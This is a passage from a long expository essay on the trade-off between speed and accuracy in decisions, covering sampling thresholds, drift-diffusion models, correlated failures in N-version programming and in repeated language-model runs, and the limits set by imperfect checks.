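Multiplying out gives 6(r + 1) > 5(r + 3), or r > 9. Drawing three samples is better than drawing one only if the action takes more than nine times as long as a sample. By the same calculation, five samples beat three when r is above 25, and seven beat five when it is above 49. In general, an agent should draw as many as k samples (for odd k of at least 3) only if r is greater than k².

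Vul and colleagues put the boundary slightly higher, stating that one sample is best for ratios "less than 10". They calculated results for a series of logarithmically spaced ratios, which may explain the difference. This matters little in practice, because at a ratio of 10, taking three samples yields only 1.5 per cent more than taking one.

If errors carry no penalty, guessing can be worthwhile. Guessing earns 0.5/r per unit of time and a single sample earns (2/3)/(r + 1), so the sample is better when 4r > 3(r + 1), or r > 3. The paper's text puts the threshold for any sampling at a ratio of "2 or greater", but at a ratio of 2, guessing earns 0.25 and one sample earns 0.22. The general formula in the paper's appendix also gives 3. The higher threshold strengthens the case for little thinking.

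| Samples | Accuracy | Best above this ratio if errors cost nothing | Best above this ratio if errors cost what successes earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | never best |
| 1 | 0.667 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 39 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 95 | 25 |
| 7 | 0.722 | 175 | 49 |

Vul and colleagues suggest that the ratio is about 10 in laboratory experiments, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering one possibility might take a few hundred milliseconds. They describe this as speculation.

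The result also depends on the uniform prior, which includes many decisions that are nearly certain or nearly hopeless. Suppose instead that the likelier action were right with probability 0.7 in every decision. If an error loses as much as a success gains, a third sample would be worthwhile at a ratio of about 3.8, and at a ratio of 10 the best number would be five. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that more samples help when p tends to be around 0.7, but hold that the best number rises far above their figures only under very constrained conditions. Five is perhaps not far above one or three, but it does mean that a single sample would no longer be the best choice.

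The best number of samples also rises with the number of options. For choices among up to 32 alternatives, it reached 75 within the range of sampling speeds that Vul and colleagues tested, although one sample was still best when sampling was slow. For decisions on a continuous scale, such as where to aim, they found that extra samples help only when the task is moderately difficult. Careful aim is useful for someone throwing a paper ball into a bin across the room. It isn't worth the time for someone throwing the ball from the Empire State Building into a bin on the street, because chance will decide the result, or for someone dropping it into a large bin just below their hand, because it will go in anyway.

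Agents can also use one sample for several decisions. A person who has thought of a rule for sorting objects can apply it to many objects without thinking of it again. If three decisions share the same samples, the sampling time is spread over three actions, which triples the effective ratio. With a ratio of 10 and errors that lose as much as successes gain, the effective ratio becomes 30, and the best number of samples rises from three to five. The two extra samples raise the average gain per decision from 0.40 to 0.43, but the decisions are no longer independent, because the same misleading samples can make all three wrong.

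A single sample can take a lot of thought. In the model, each sample must come from exactly the right distribution and be independent of the others. Statisticians' methods for sampling from complicated distributions usually need many steps to produce one such sample, and Vul and colleagues expect that the mind is also slow to produce one. The argument therefore supports stopping after few samples when each one is slow compared with acting, but it doesn't show that an agent should cut short the work that goes into a sample.

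### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An agent that always draws three samples wastes time when the first two agree, because the third cannot change the majority. With the uniform prior, this happens two-thirds of the time, so an agent that stops once two samples agree needs 2⅓ samples on average, with the same accuracy. Stopping early lowers the ratio at which drawing more than one sample becomes worthwhile from 9 to 5.7 if an error loses as much as a success gains, and from 39 to 25.7 if errors carry no penalty.

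The general method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed at Columbia University during the Second World War as a cheaper way to inspect factory output. The agent has two hypotheses and, after each observation, calculates how many times more probable all the evidence so far would be under the first than under the second. It accepts the first hypothesis if this ratio rises above an upper limit, accepts the second if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise makes another observation.

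For example, suppose a coin lands on one side 70 per cent of the time, but the agent doesn't know which side. Each head multiplies the odds that heads is the favoured side by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same number, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of heads and tails. If the agent starts with even odds and stops when either side leads by two, the odds in favour of that side are 49 to 9, and the agent is right with probability 0.845. It needs 3.4 tosses on average. An agent that always tossed the coin five times and followed the majority would use more tosses and be slightly less accurate, with a 0.837 probability of being right.

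Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other method reaches the same accuracy with fewer observations on average. Their proof applies only when the quality of the evidence is constant. If some coins are strongly biased and others almost fair, and the agent cannot tell them apart beforehand, a fixed limit may not be best.

Once the agent has chosen its limits, the test determines when to stop. The limits that give the highest reward rate are easiest to study when evidence arrives as a continuous stream, where the test becomes the drift-diffusion model that psychologists use to describe quick choices between two options. A number representing the evidence starts at zero, halfway between two thresholds. It drifts towards the threshold for the correct answer, while noise pushes it up and down at random. The agent chooses the answer whose threshold the number reaches first, so it makes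 an error whenever noise carries the number to the wrong one. Neuroscientists have recorded similar activity in some brain areas of monkeys judging the direction of moving dots, with the activity rising to a threshold just before the animal responds.

Nguyen, Josić and Kilpatrick (2018), in *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model*, set out the calculation. Let the evidence drift by one unit a second, let D measure the strength of the noise, and let the thresholds lie at a distance θ on either side of the starting point. Then

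accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−θ/D))

average decision time = θ × (1 − e^(−θ/D))/(1 + e^(−θ/D))

reward rate = accuracy ÷ (average decision time + delay before the next decision)

With D = 1, a delay of 2 seconds and no penalty for errors, these formulas give:

| Threshold θ | Accuracy | Average decision time (seconds) | Correct decisions a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 15.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 17.3 |
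| 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.52 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.72 | 12.1 |

The best threshold is about 0.79, and an agent that uses it is wrong nearly a third of the time. With a threshold of 2, the agent is right in 88 per cent of its decisions but earns no more than it would by guessing (a threshold of zero). In general, an agent whose threshold equals the delay earns exactly as much as one that guesses, and an agent with a higher threshold earns less.

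The best threshold is above zero because the first bit of evidence takes almost no time. Near zero, accuracy rises in proportion to the threshold, while decision time rises only with its square, so doubling a very small threshold doubles the gain in accuracy but adds very little to the two-second delay. Very high thresholds are bad because almost no chance of error remains, so each additional unit adds about a second to the decision but barely improves accuracy. In the sampling model, guessing was sometimes best because the agent could take only whole samples and could not gather a little evidence in almost no time.

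The best threshold satisfies

e^(θ/D) + θ/D = 1 + delay/D

so a longer delay calls for a higher threshold. With a delay of 10 seconds instead of 2, the agent should aim for an accuracy of 0.90 instead of 0.69. If the delay shrinks to nothing, so does the best threshold. This is the effect of start-up cost again. An agent that has to wait a long time between decisions loses proportionally little by thinking for another second.

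A time penalty works the same way. *Robust versus optimal strategies for two-alternative forced choice tasks* (Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Holmes, 2010) includes an extra delay after each error, and in its formula the best threshold depends on the sum of the ordinary delay and this penalty. If each error in the example adds a 2-second penalty, the total delay is 4 seconds and the best accuracy rises to 0.79.

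So far the decisions have been unrelated. Nguyen and colleagues show that if the right answer tends to stay the same from one decision to the next, an agent should start each decision with its evidence already partway towards the previous answer, which shortens the decision. In a finite series of such decisions, the agent gets the highest reward rate by thinking longer at the beginning and answering more quickly towards the end, because the later decisions benefit from the accuracy of the early ones.

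### How people compare with the best strategy

Zacksenhouse and colleagues used results from 80 people in two experiments. In one, 20 people judged the direction of moving dots in seven-minute blocks and earned one cent for each correct answer. In the other, 60 people worked in four-minute blocks, judging whether stars filled more or fewer than half of 100 positions on a screen. The delay before the next trial was 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds, and in some blocks an error added another 1.5 seconds. The experimenters told everyone to earn as much as possible. Each block had a fixed length, so slow answers left less time for other trials.

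People who see the dots poorly should use a different threshold from people who see them well, but the drift-diffusion model predicts a relationship that holds for both. For any given error rate, it specifies how long the average decision should take relative to the total delay, including any penalty. This ratio is small when the task is very easy, because the evidence is clear at once, and also when the task is nearly impossible, because guessing is then as good as looking. It peaks at only 19 per cent, when the error rate is about 17 per cent.

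Only the 30 per cent of subjects who earned the most came close to this relationship. The others took too long. The researchers grouped the subjects by earnings, so we would expect the highest earners to be nearest to the strategy that maximises earnings, though skill at the task must also have helped to put them in that group.

Zacksenhouse and colleagues reject the explanation that the rest tried to follow the best strategy but misjudged the delays. They argue that such mistakes should make some people too fast and others too slow. About half of the highest earners' results were on the fast side, compared with only a quarter for the middle 60 per cent of subjects and none for the bottom 10 per cent.

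They therefore tested two strategies for an agent that is unsure of its conditions. A maximin agent takes the range of delays it considers possible and picks the threshold with the highest worst-case reward rate within that range. Because the reward rate is lowest when delays are longest, this agent acts as if the longest delay in the range were the real one, and it thinks for longer. A robust-satisficing agent starts from a reward rate it would accept and picks the threshold that guarantees this rate under the widest range of delays.

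Over all 80 subjects, the data were about 14 times as likely under maximin with uncertain delays as under robust-satisficing, and about 43 times as likely as under a theory in which people maximise their reward rate but also value accuracy separately. The pure reward-rate strategy fitted far worse than all of these. Uncertainty about how clear the evidence was, rather than about the delays, did not explain the results well.

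But maximin may describe the slowness of these subjects without explaining it. The model has one adjustable number, the relative error that a person allows for in estimating the delay. The best fit was 22 per cent for the highest earners, about 100 per cent for the middle group and 584 per cent for the lowest. The last figure implies that people who had just sat through dozens of one-second delays prepared for a delay of nearly seven seconds, which is hard to believe. The predicted decision times would also be the same if people were not cautious but overestimated every delay by the same percentage. The argument from mistakes in both directions rules out random misjudgement, but not a shared tendency to overestimate.

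A simpler explanation for the slowness may be that it barely lowers the reward rate. In one example from Zacksenhouse and colleagues, setting the threshold 25 per cent above or below the best value reduces the reward rate by only about 1.3 per cent. A person would need a great many trials to notice such a small difference. This could explain the modest slowness of the middle group, but hardly that of the lowest earners, some of whom took ten times as long as other subjects.

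Psychologists at Heidelberg University tested whether people could learn to be faster. *Information Costs in Sample-Based Decisions* (McCaughey, 2023) describes a task in which green arrows pointing up and magenta arrows pointing down appear one after another. Participants decide which kind a source produces more often, or which of two sources produces more green arrows. They can stop and answer at any time, but the session has a fixed length, so waiting for more arrows means making fewer decisions. According to McCaughey, it is usually better to move on after two or three arrows, because the first few arrows of the next decision add more accuracy than further arrows in the current one.

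Participants waited for far more arrows than that, and did not improve in any of four experiments designed to help them. In a further experiment, some participants competed with a computer-controlled rival that used a nearly optimal strategy. Both players saw the same arrows, and only the one who stopped first could answer. Participants sped up considerably while competing. Once the rival was gone, they needed only slightly fewer arrows than people who had never faced it, and they still thought a moderate speed was more efficient than a fast one. Others watched a virtual teammate use a nearly optimal strategy without any competition, but did not conclude that fast was best either.

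These results seem to conflict with *One and Done?*, in which people appear to decide from very few samples. The samples there were thoughts, whereas in the Heidelberg task they were arrows on a screen, and people may take more samples when looking than when thinking. Vul and colleagues argue that both kinds of sampling should follow similar principles, and cite studies in which people gathered little evidence from the world before deciding. The Heidelberg task at least shows that people sometimes gather more.

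Penalties for error may explain part of the difference. In the usual version of the Heidelberg task, a correct answer earned a point and a wrong one lost a point. When wrong answers carried no penalty, participants waited for fewer arrows, but the best number fell too, and they ended up even less efficient relative to the best strategy. When a wrong answer lost three points, they waited for more arrows. McCaughey notes that the number they had used before this change was already large enough for the three-point penalty. So participants adjusted in the right direction, but they started from a number suited to heavier penalties. Outside the laboratory, many errors do lose more than a correct decision gains, and participants may have brought habits from such situations to the task.

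Other evidence suggests that people adjust their effort to what is at stake. Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 earlier studies in which people repeatedly predicted which of two options would pay. People in such studies often choose an option that pays 70 per cent of the time on about 70 per cent of trials, though always choosing it would earn more. An agent that drew a single sample for each choice would do the same. People came closer to always choosing the better option in the studies where doing so would have earned them more money, as if they were drawing more samples. The correlation between the logarithms of the stakes and of the estimated number of samples was 0.61 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). This result supports the claim that people think harder when more depends on the answer, but not the claim that they think for the right amount of time.

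Another explanation McCaughey gives for the Heidelberg results is that people notice errors more easily than lost time. Participants saw after every decision whether they had been right, but they didn't see the decisions they could have made while waiting. School and work probably strengthen this habit, since exams reward correct answers but give little credit for finishing early.

To test this, the researchers charged participants points for each arrow instead of making them wait, so the cost of information came out of the earnings from each decision. Across four prices, participants bought too many arrows at some and too few at others, with no general preference for accuracy. This fits the explanation, but the best number of arrows also varied more with price than the number participants bought, which alone would produce errors in both directions. Participants didn't get better at choosing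 how many to buy, even with clearer feedback over many more trials.

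## When attempts share the same error

We calculated the 0.925 chance of at least one success in six quick attempts by assuming that the attempts were independent, but attempts by the same agent at the same task rarely are. For example, an agent that misreads a question will probably misread it all six times. A shared error is common to every attempt, so repeating the attempts cannot remove it.

### A fault in the quick method

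Suppose that the quick method cannot work at all on 15 per cent of tasks, and that the agent cannot tell these tasks from the others. Its records still show an average accuracy of 0.35, so on the remaining 85 per cent the quick method must succeed with probability 0.35/0.85, or 0.412. On those tasks, six attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.588^6 = 0.959. Over all tasks the chance is

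0.85 × 0.959 = 0.815

which is well below the careful attempt's 0.90. More attempts hardly help:

| Quick attempts | Chance of at least one success, independent | Chance of at least one success, shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.578 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.677 |
| 6 | 0.925 | 0.815 |
| 12 | 0.994 | 0.849 |
| 24 | 1.000 | 0.850 |

No number of quick attempts can exceed 0.85. The six quick attempts started with only a small lead, so a much rarer fault would also reverse the result. If the average accuracy stays at 0.35, a fault in 4 per cent of tasks is enough to put the careful attempt ahead.

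However, this assumes that the careful attempt succeeds as often on the faulty tasks as on the others. If the fault defeats it too, its accuracy falls to 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765, and six quick attempts are still better. The two plans tie when the careful attempt succeeds on about a third of the faulty tasks. So the careful attempt wins only if its extra time finds or avoids the fault often enough. Rereading the question might do this, but working more neatly from the same misreading would not. (A wrongly stated goal is also a shared error, and careful work may not reveal it.)

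Under the other success rules, a shared fault leaves the average number of successes at 2.1 but raises the chance that all six attempts succeed from 0.002 to 0.004. This chance rises because successes, like failures, now tend to occur together.

### When accuracy varies from task to task

The shared fault is an extreme case of something more common, which is that some tasks are harder than others. Let p be the accuracy on a particular task, and let m be the average of p over all tasks. If attempts at any one task are independent, then

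chance of at least one success = 1 − average of (1 − p)^n

where the average runs over tasks. The earlier formula used (1 − m)^n instead. With more than one attempt, that figure is always too low if p varies, so the formula overstates the value of retries. For two attempts, the difference is exactly the variance of p:

chance that both fail = (1 − m)² + variance of p

Suppose accuracy is 0.60 on half the tasks and 0.10 on the other half. The average is still 0.35 and no task is impossible, but six attempts at a task produce at least one success only 73 per cent of the time. Six attempts average 3.6 successes on the easy tasks, more than are needed, and 0.6 on the hard ones.

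A retry matters only after a failure, and failures happen mostly on hard tasks. After one failure, the chance that the task is hard rises from 0.50 to 0.69, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 0.35 to 0.25. The average success rate over all tasks is therefore correct for first attempts but too high for second ones.

In this example, enough attempts would solve every task. The number needed depends on how many tasks have an accuracy near zero. If every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally common, the chance that n attempts all fail is 1/(n + 1), which is one in ten after 9 attempts and one in a hundred after 99. On any one task, each further attempt multiplies the chance of failure by the same factor. Over all tasks, however, the chance of failure follows a power law, so the agent needs about ten times as many attempts to make failure ten times rarer.

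More generally, suppose that for small x the share of tasks with accuracy below x is proportional to x^a. The chance that n attempts all fail then falls roughly in proportion to n^(−a). Halving the failures takes four times as many attempts if a is 0.5, and sixteen times as many if a is 0.25. After n attempts, most of the remaining failures are on tasks with an accuracy of around 1/n or less. With only a few attempts, a slow power-law decline in failures looks much like the fixed ceiling that the shared fault produced.

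### Programs by different authors

People can try to avoid shared errors by giving each attempt to a different person. In N-version programming, several programmers separately write versions of the same program, and the system runs them all and uses the output that most of them agree on. One correct version is not enough, because the system has no way to identify it.

The idea of software redundancy comes from hardware, where engineers install spare parts. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the report of a NASA study, explains why the analogy may fail. Hardware parts that wear out tend to fail independently, so spares can greatly improve reliability. Software doesn't wear out; its failures come from design faults, and different designers may make the same mistake.

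In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

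Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, compared with about two times expected if their failures were independent.

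Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, so different people go wrong in the same places. Compilers and tests may also catch the unusual slips but miss the common misconceptions. If so, testing each version more thoroughly would make failures rarer, but a larger proportion of the remaining failures would occur in more than one version.

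Several programs were still better than one. The average failure rate for groups of three was about 0.00004, roughly 18 times lower than for single programs. But if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001. An engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the safety of using three versions.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics held that the students had followed a casual process rather than the proper method, that 200 tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance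 and only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The best evidence for their side is the NASA study, whose team included one of the critics. It tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also found that failures were not independent.

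The critics could still be right that a stricter process leads to fewer shared faults. Testing this would have required comparing the two processes on the same task, and according to Knight and Leveson nobody had done so. They claimed only that independence did not hold for their particular problem.

### Repeated runs of AI systems

The question has returned because language models have made it much cheaper to write a program many times, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. Most developers who use retries run the same model again, so there is even more opportunity for shared errors than there was with 27 separate students.

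In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a system based on a small language model, Qwen3-14B, five times on each of 86 problems in cloud software. The system succeeded at least once on 31.4 per cent of the problems in one run, 51.2 per cent in two, 58.1 per cent in three and 66.3 per cent in five. If the runs had been independent, with a 31.4 per cent chance of success on every problem, the figures would have been 53 per cent for two runs, 68 per cent for three and 85 per cent for five.

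This comparison understates the gap, because the first run happened to be the worst of the five. The average accuracy was 0.386. The number of successes on each task allows us to average over every possible order of the runs, which removes the luck of the order:

| Runs | Tasks solved, in the actual order | Tasks solved, averaged over all orders | Prediction for independent runs at 0.386 |
|---|---|---|---|
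| 1 | 31.4% | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| 2 | 51.2% | 50.8% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 58.1% | 57.9% | 76.9% |
| 5 | 66.3% | 66.3% | 91.3% |

Yang and colleagues recommend two runs when cost matters, because the second run added 19.8 percentage points. Averaged over all possible orders of the runs, the second run adds only 12 points and the third adds 7, so the case for stopping at two is weaker than it appears.

Much of the 25-point gap between 91.3 and 66.3 per cent comes from differences in difficulty. An average run succeeded on 67 per cent of the tasks that involved detecting whether a fault was present, but on only 8 per cent of those that involved finding its root cause. If accuracy were the same for all tasks of one type and runs were independent, five runs would have solved 79 per cent of all tasks. Differences between the four types of task therefore account for about half of the gap. The rest must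 come from differences within each type, which could be ordinary differences in difficulty or faults that make some tasks impossible for this system.

All five runs failed on 29 tasks, which Yang and colleagues describe as hard limits of the system's capability. Five failures are not enough to show this, because a system that solves a task 10 per cent of the time still has a 59 per cent chance of failing it five times in a row. A further-trained version of the system solved some of these tasks.

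A steady success rate is also weak evidence that runs share the same failures. The system completed exactly 3 of the 13 repair tasks in each of five runs, and Yang and colleagues infer that the failures were not random. But the runs together completed 6 tasks, so they did not all fail on the same ones.

### The ceiling on retries

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* tests coding models over many more attempts. On one set of 378 programming tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) achieved 83 per cent of the gain from 50 attempts after four attempts and 93 per cent after eight. The attempts ran in parallel, so four took only 1.35 times as long as one, eight took 1.73 times as long, and 50 took 8.9 times as long. An agent that has to make its attempts one after another does not save this time.

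The sign of shared errors is that the model improved only from 70 per cent to 79 per cent after 50 attempts, when independent attempts would have reached practically 100. Imperfect checks explain some of the shortfall, since the model wrote at least one correct program for 87 per cent of the tasks, but it wrote none for the other 13 per cent. An early gain is not itself a sign of shared errors, because independent attempts with an accuracy of 0.70 would also achieve 97 per cent of their gain by the fourth attempt.

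On a harder set, LiveCodeBench, the same model wrote a correct program for 37 per cent of the tasks within 50 attempts and for 43 per cent in a separate trial with 500. If the two trials are comparable, ten times as many attempts removed only about a tenth of the remaining failures. If failures follow a power law, its exponent would be about 0.04, and halving them would take millions of times as many attempts, so the success rate has in practice reached a ceiling.

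Some shared errors have trivial causes. In another trial on LiveCodeBench, a program counted only if the model had put it in a marked code block. A 27-billion-parameter model did so in about a quarter of its attempts. If the omissions had been independent, 50 attempts at a task would almost certainly have included several correctly formatted programs, but on 93 of the 175 tasks there were none. Correctly formatted programs passed the tests 63 per cent of the time, so a clearer formatting instruction might have achieved more than hundreds of further attempts.

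If we treat a larger model as the more careful method, we can also use the study to test when care is worth the extra effort. As models grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters, the accuracy of a single attempt rose by 8 to 16 points on three sets of tasks. But the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in 50 attempts varied by only 1 to 2 points. The larger models mostly solved the same tasks more reliably, and retries with a smaller model can make up this difference. On LiveCodeBench, the share varied by 13 points, so the larger models also solved tasks that the smallest model almost never solved.

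### Varying the method

If repeated attempts share a fault, the agent should change whatever the fault depends on. Suppose a second quick method also has an average accuracy of 0.35 and a fault on 15 per cent of tasks, but its fault is independent of the first method's. Six attempts with one method succeed at least once with probability 0.815. Making three attempts with each method raises this to 0.896, almost as good as the careful attempt. Using six methods with independent faults once each would bring it back to 0.925.

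Switching to a second method can help even if it is less accurate than the first. With an average accuracy of 0.30 instead of 0.35, it still raises the chance of success to 0.877. The overlap between the methods' faults matters more. If the second method also can't solve half the tasks the first method can't solve, two equally accurate methods reach 0.862. If the faults always coincide, the agent gains nothing by switching.

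Yang and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model than Qwen, once on each of the 86 tasks, using a different agent program. Sonnet failed on 37 tasks, and at least one of the five Qwen runs succeeded on 20 of those. Sonnet and all five Qwen runs failed on the other 17, compared with the 12 or 13 expected if the two models' failures were independent, so their errors were correlated but far from identical. The single Sonnet run solved 12 of the 29 tasks that all five Qwen runs had failed, whereas a fifth Qwen run added only three tasks on average. Part of that advantage comes from Sonnet's higher accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how much a different but equally accurate model would add.

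Knight and Leveson warned against relying on chance to make attempts different. They noted that hardware designers look for ways all copies could fail together, then change the design to remove them. An agent can do something similar by identifying what it relies on in every attempt, such as one reading of the question or one source of data, and changing that first. If what the attempts share is wrong, varying the rest of the method won't correct the error.

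### Estimating the overlap and deciding when to stop

An agent can run a pilot, a small trial on similar tasks with known answers, to measure how often its attempts fail together. Suppose it makes two quick attempts at each of 100 tasks. Both should fail on about 42 tasks if the attempts are independent, and on about 44 if they share the fault from the running example. Chance variation would easily hide that difference. With up to six attempts at each task, all should fail on about 8 tasks if the attempts are independent and about 19 if they share the fault, a difference that is usually large enough to detect.

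This pilot takes more than 40 hours even if the agent stops at the first success on each task, so it makes sense only for a method that the agent will use often. Existing records may work instead if they group the attempts by task, since an overall success rate alone doesn't show overlap.

For systems that must almost never fail, no pilot is long enough to measure how often several versions fail together. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failures at such levels of reliability. Knight and Leveson write that critical systems on US airliners must in practice fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, which is too long for engineers to wait for even one failure.

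During the work itself, each failure is evidence of a shared fault. In the running example, the probabilities change as follows:

| Failures so far | Chance that the fault is present | Chance that the next quick attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

If the attempts were independent, the last column would stay at 0.35. When to stop depends on what else the agent could do with the next ten minutes. An agent paid for each success, with plenty of similar tasks waiting, should move on after the first failure, since its chance of success is 0.35 on a new task and only 0.32 on the old one. An agent that has to finish this task should switch methods once another method is more likely to succeed. The second method, with an accuracy of 0.30, becomes the better choice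 after two failures.

How attempts fail can be more informative than how many fail. Three attempts that stop at the same step with the same error message probably have a common cause, and the agent should look for it before trying a fourth. Three unrelated failures look more like bad luck, although Knight and Leveson's programs often failed together because of faults that seemed unrelated.

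## Recognising success and deciding what to try next

So far the agent has known at once whether an attempt worked, and repetition depends on this. An agent that makes six quick attempts but cannot tell good results from bad has to pick one at random, so its probability of being right is 0.35, the same as with one quick attempt. The careful attempt doesn't have this problem because it produces only one result.

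A check is any test of whether an attempt has succeeded. Most checks are sometimes wrong, either passing a wrong result (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative).

### The ceiling set by an imperfect check

Suppose that the check passes every correct result and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and that the agent stops at the first pass. A quick attempt is correct and passes with probability 0.35. It is wrong and passes with probability 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.065. Otherwise the check rejects it, and the agent tries again. Of all the results that pass, the correct share is

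0.35/(0.35 + 0.065) = 0.843

A rejection puts the agent back where it started, so a result that passes on the sixth attempt is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first. Further attempts only make it more likely that something passes.

| Quick attempts allowed | Accepts a correct result | Accepts a wrong result | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.065 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.342 |
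| 3 | 0.675 | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.810 | 0.150 | 0.040 |
| 12 | 0.842 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| 24 | 0.843 | 0.157 | 0.000 |

With a perfect check, six quick attempts were slightly better than the careful one, but with this check they are worse, at 0.81 against 0.90, and no number of extra attempts would close the gap.

For the general formula, let τ be the probability that the check passes a correct result and f the probability that it passes a wrong one. An attempt is correct and passes with probability τp, and it passes, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Then

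chance of accepting a correct result within n attempts = (τp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes. It approaches 1 as n grows, so the product approaches the first factor but never exceeds it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the same formula holds for an agent that makes all n attempts and then chooses at random among those that pass.

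The ceiling is easier to understand as odds:

odds that an accepted result is right = p/(1 − p) × τ/f

A quick attempt starts with odds of 0.35 to 0.65 of being correct, and passing the check multiplies those odds by ten, to about 5.4 to 1. Making more attempts doesn't change these odds. To improve them, the agent needs either a more accurate method or a check that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

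Small values of f matter here because the quick attempts were only slightly ahead. If the check passes 2 per cent of wrong results, six quick attempts only tie with the careful one. If it passes more than 6 per cent, the ceiling falls below 0.90.

### How strict the check should be

An agent can often make a check stricter, for example by demanding a higher score, but a stricter check usually rejects more correct results too. Suppose a strict check passes 1 per cent of wrong results and only half of correct ones. Its ceiling is 0.96, compared with 0.84 for the original check. But with six attempts the agent accepts a correct result only 67 per cent of the time, because in 30 per cent of cases nothing passes. The strict check is better only if the agent has time for at least 11 attempts.

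Iyengar found this pattern in records of an AI system that repairs software and a language model that judges each repair. When the system made one attempt per problem, rejecting repairs that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because the check rejected correct repairs and the system had no second attempt to replace them. A planning program that estimated the error rates from a small pilot chose no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Across several sets of tasks, a version of this planner came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one set.

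### What experiments with imperfect checks found

AI researchers took an interest in the ceiling when developers began to hope that a weak language model could match a strong one by trying again until its answer passed a check. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this on two sets of short programming tasks. For each task, they used a few tests as the check and a much larger set as the measure of whether a program was correct. Among programs that passed the check, those from weaker models failed the larger set more often. For some of these models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could have made them as reliable as GPT-4o.

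Stroebl and his colleagues also considered the harm done by accepting a wrong program. They scored a correct program as +1, no program as 0 and a wrong program as a loss of up to 8, ignoring the cost of computation. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, and with a high enough loss it was zero.

This is more than the simple formula predicts. If every task had the same accuracy, an accepted result would always have the same chance of being right, so an attempt worth making once would be worth making again. Stroebl and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks pass early, so the results that pass late come mostly from hard tasks, where a larger share of accepted results are wrong.

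The mixture from the previous section, where accuracy is 0.60 on half the tasks and 0.10 on the rest, shows the size of this effect. If the check passes 10 per cent of wrong results, a result that passes on the first attempt is right 84 per cent of the time. This falls to 69 per cent if the first pass comes on the third attempt, and to 55 per cent if it comes on the sixth. An agent that loses twice as much from a wrong result as it gains from a right one needs a result to be at least twice as likely to be right as wrong, so it should give up after three attempts, or after one if it loses four times as much.

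*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which studies how models learn from their own solutions to mathematical problems, makes the same point in terms of the pass rate, s. The share of accepted results that are wrong is f(1 − p)/s, so for a given f this share rises quickly as s falls. If a check passes every correct result and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and one attempt in eight passes, then 78 per cent of the passes are false. If only one in ten passes, all the passes are false. When human experts re-examined a sample of accepted solutions, the false share did rise with the number of attempts a problem had needed. Language models that judged the same solutions underestimated the false share.

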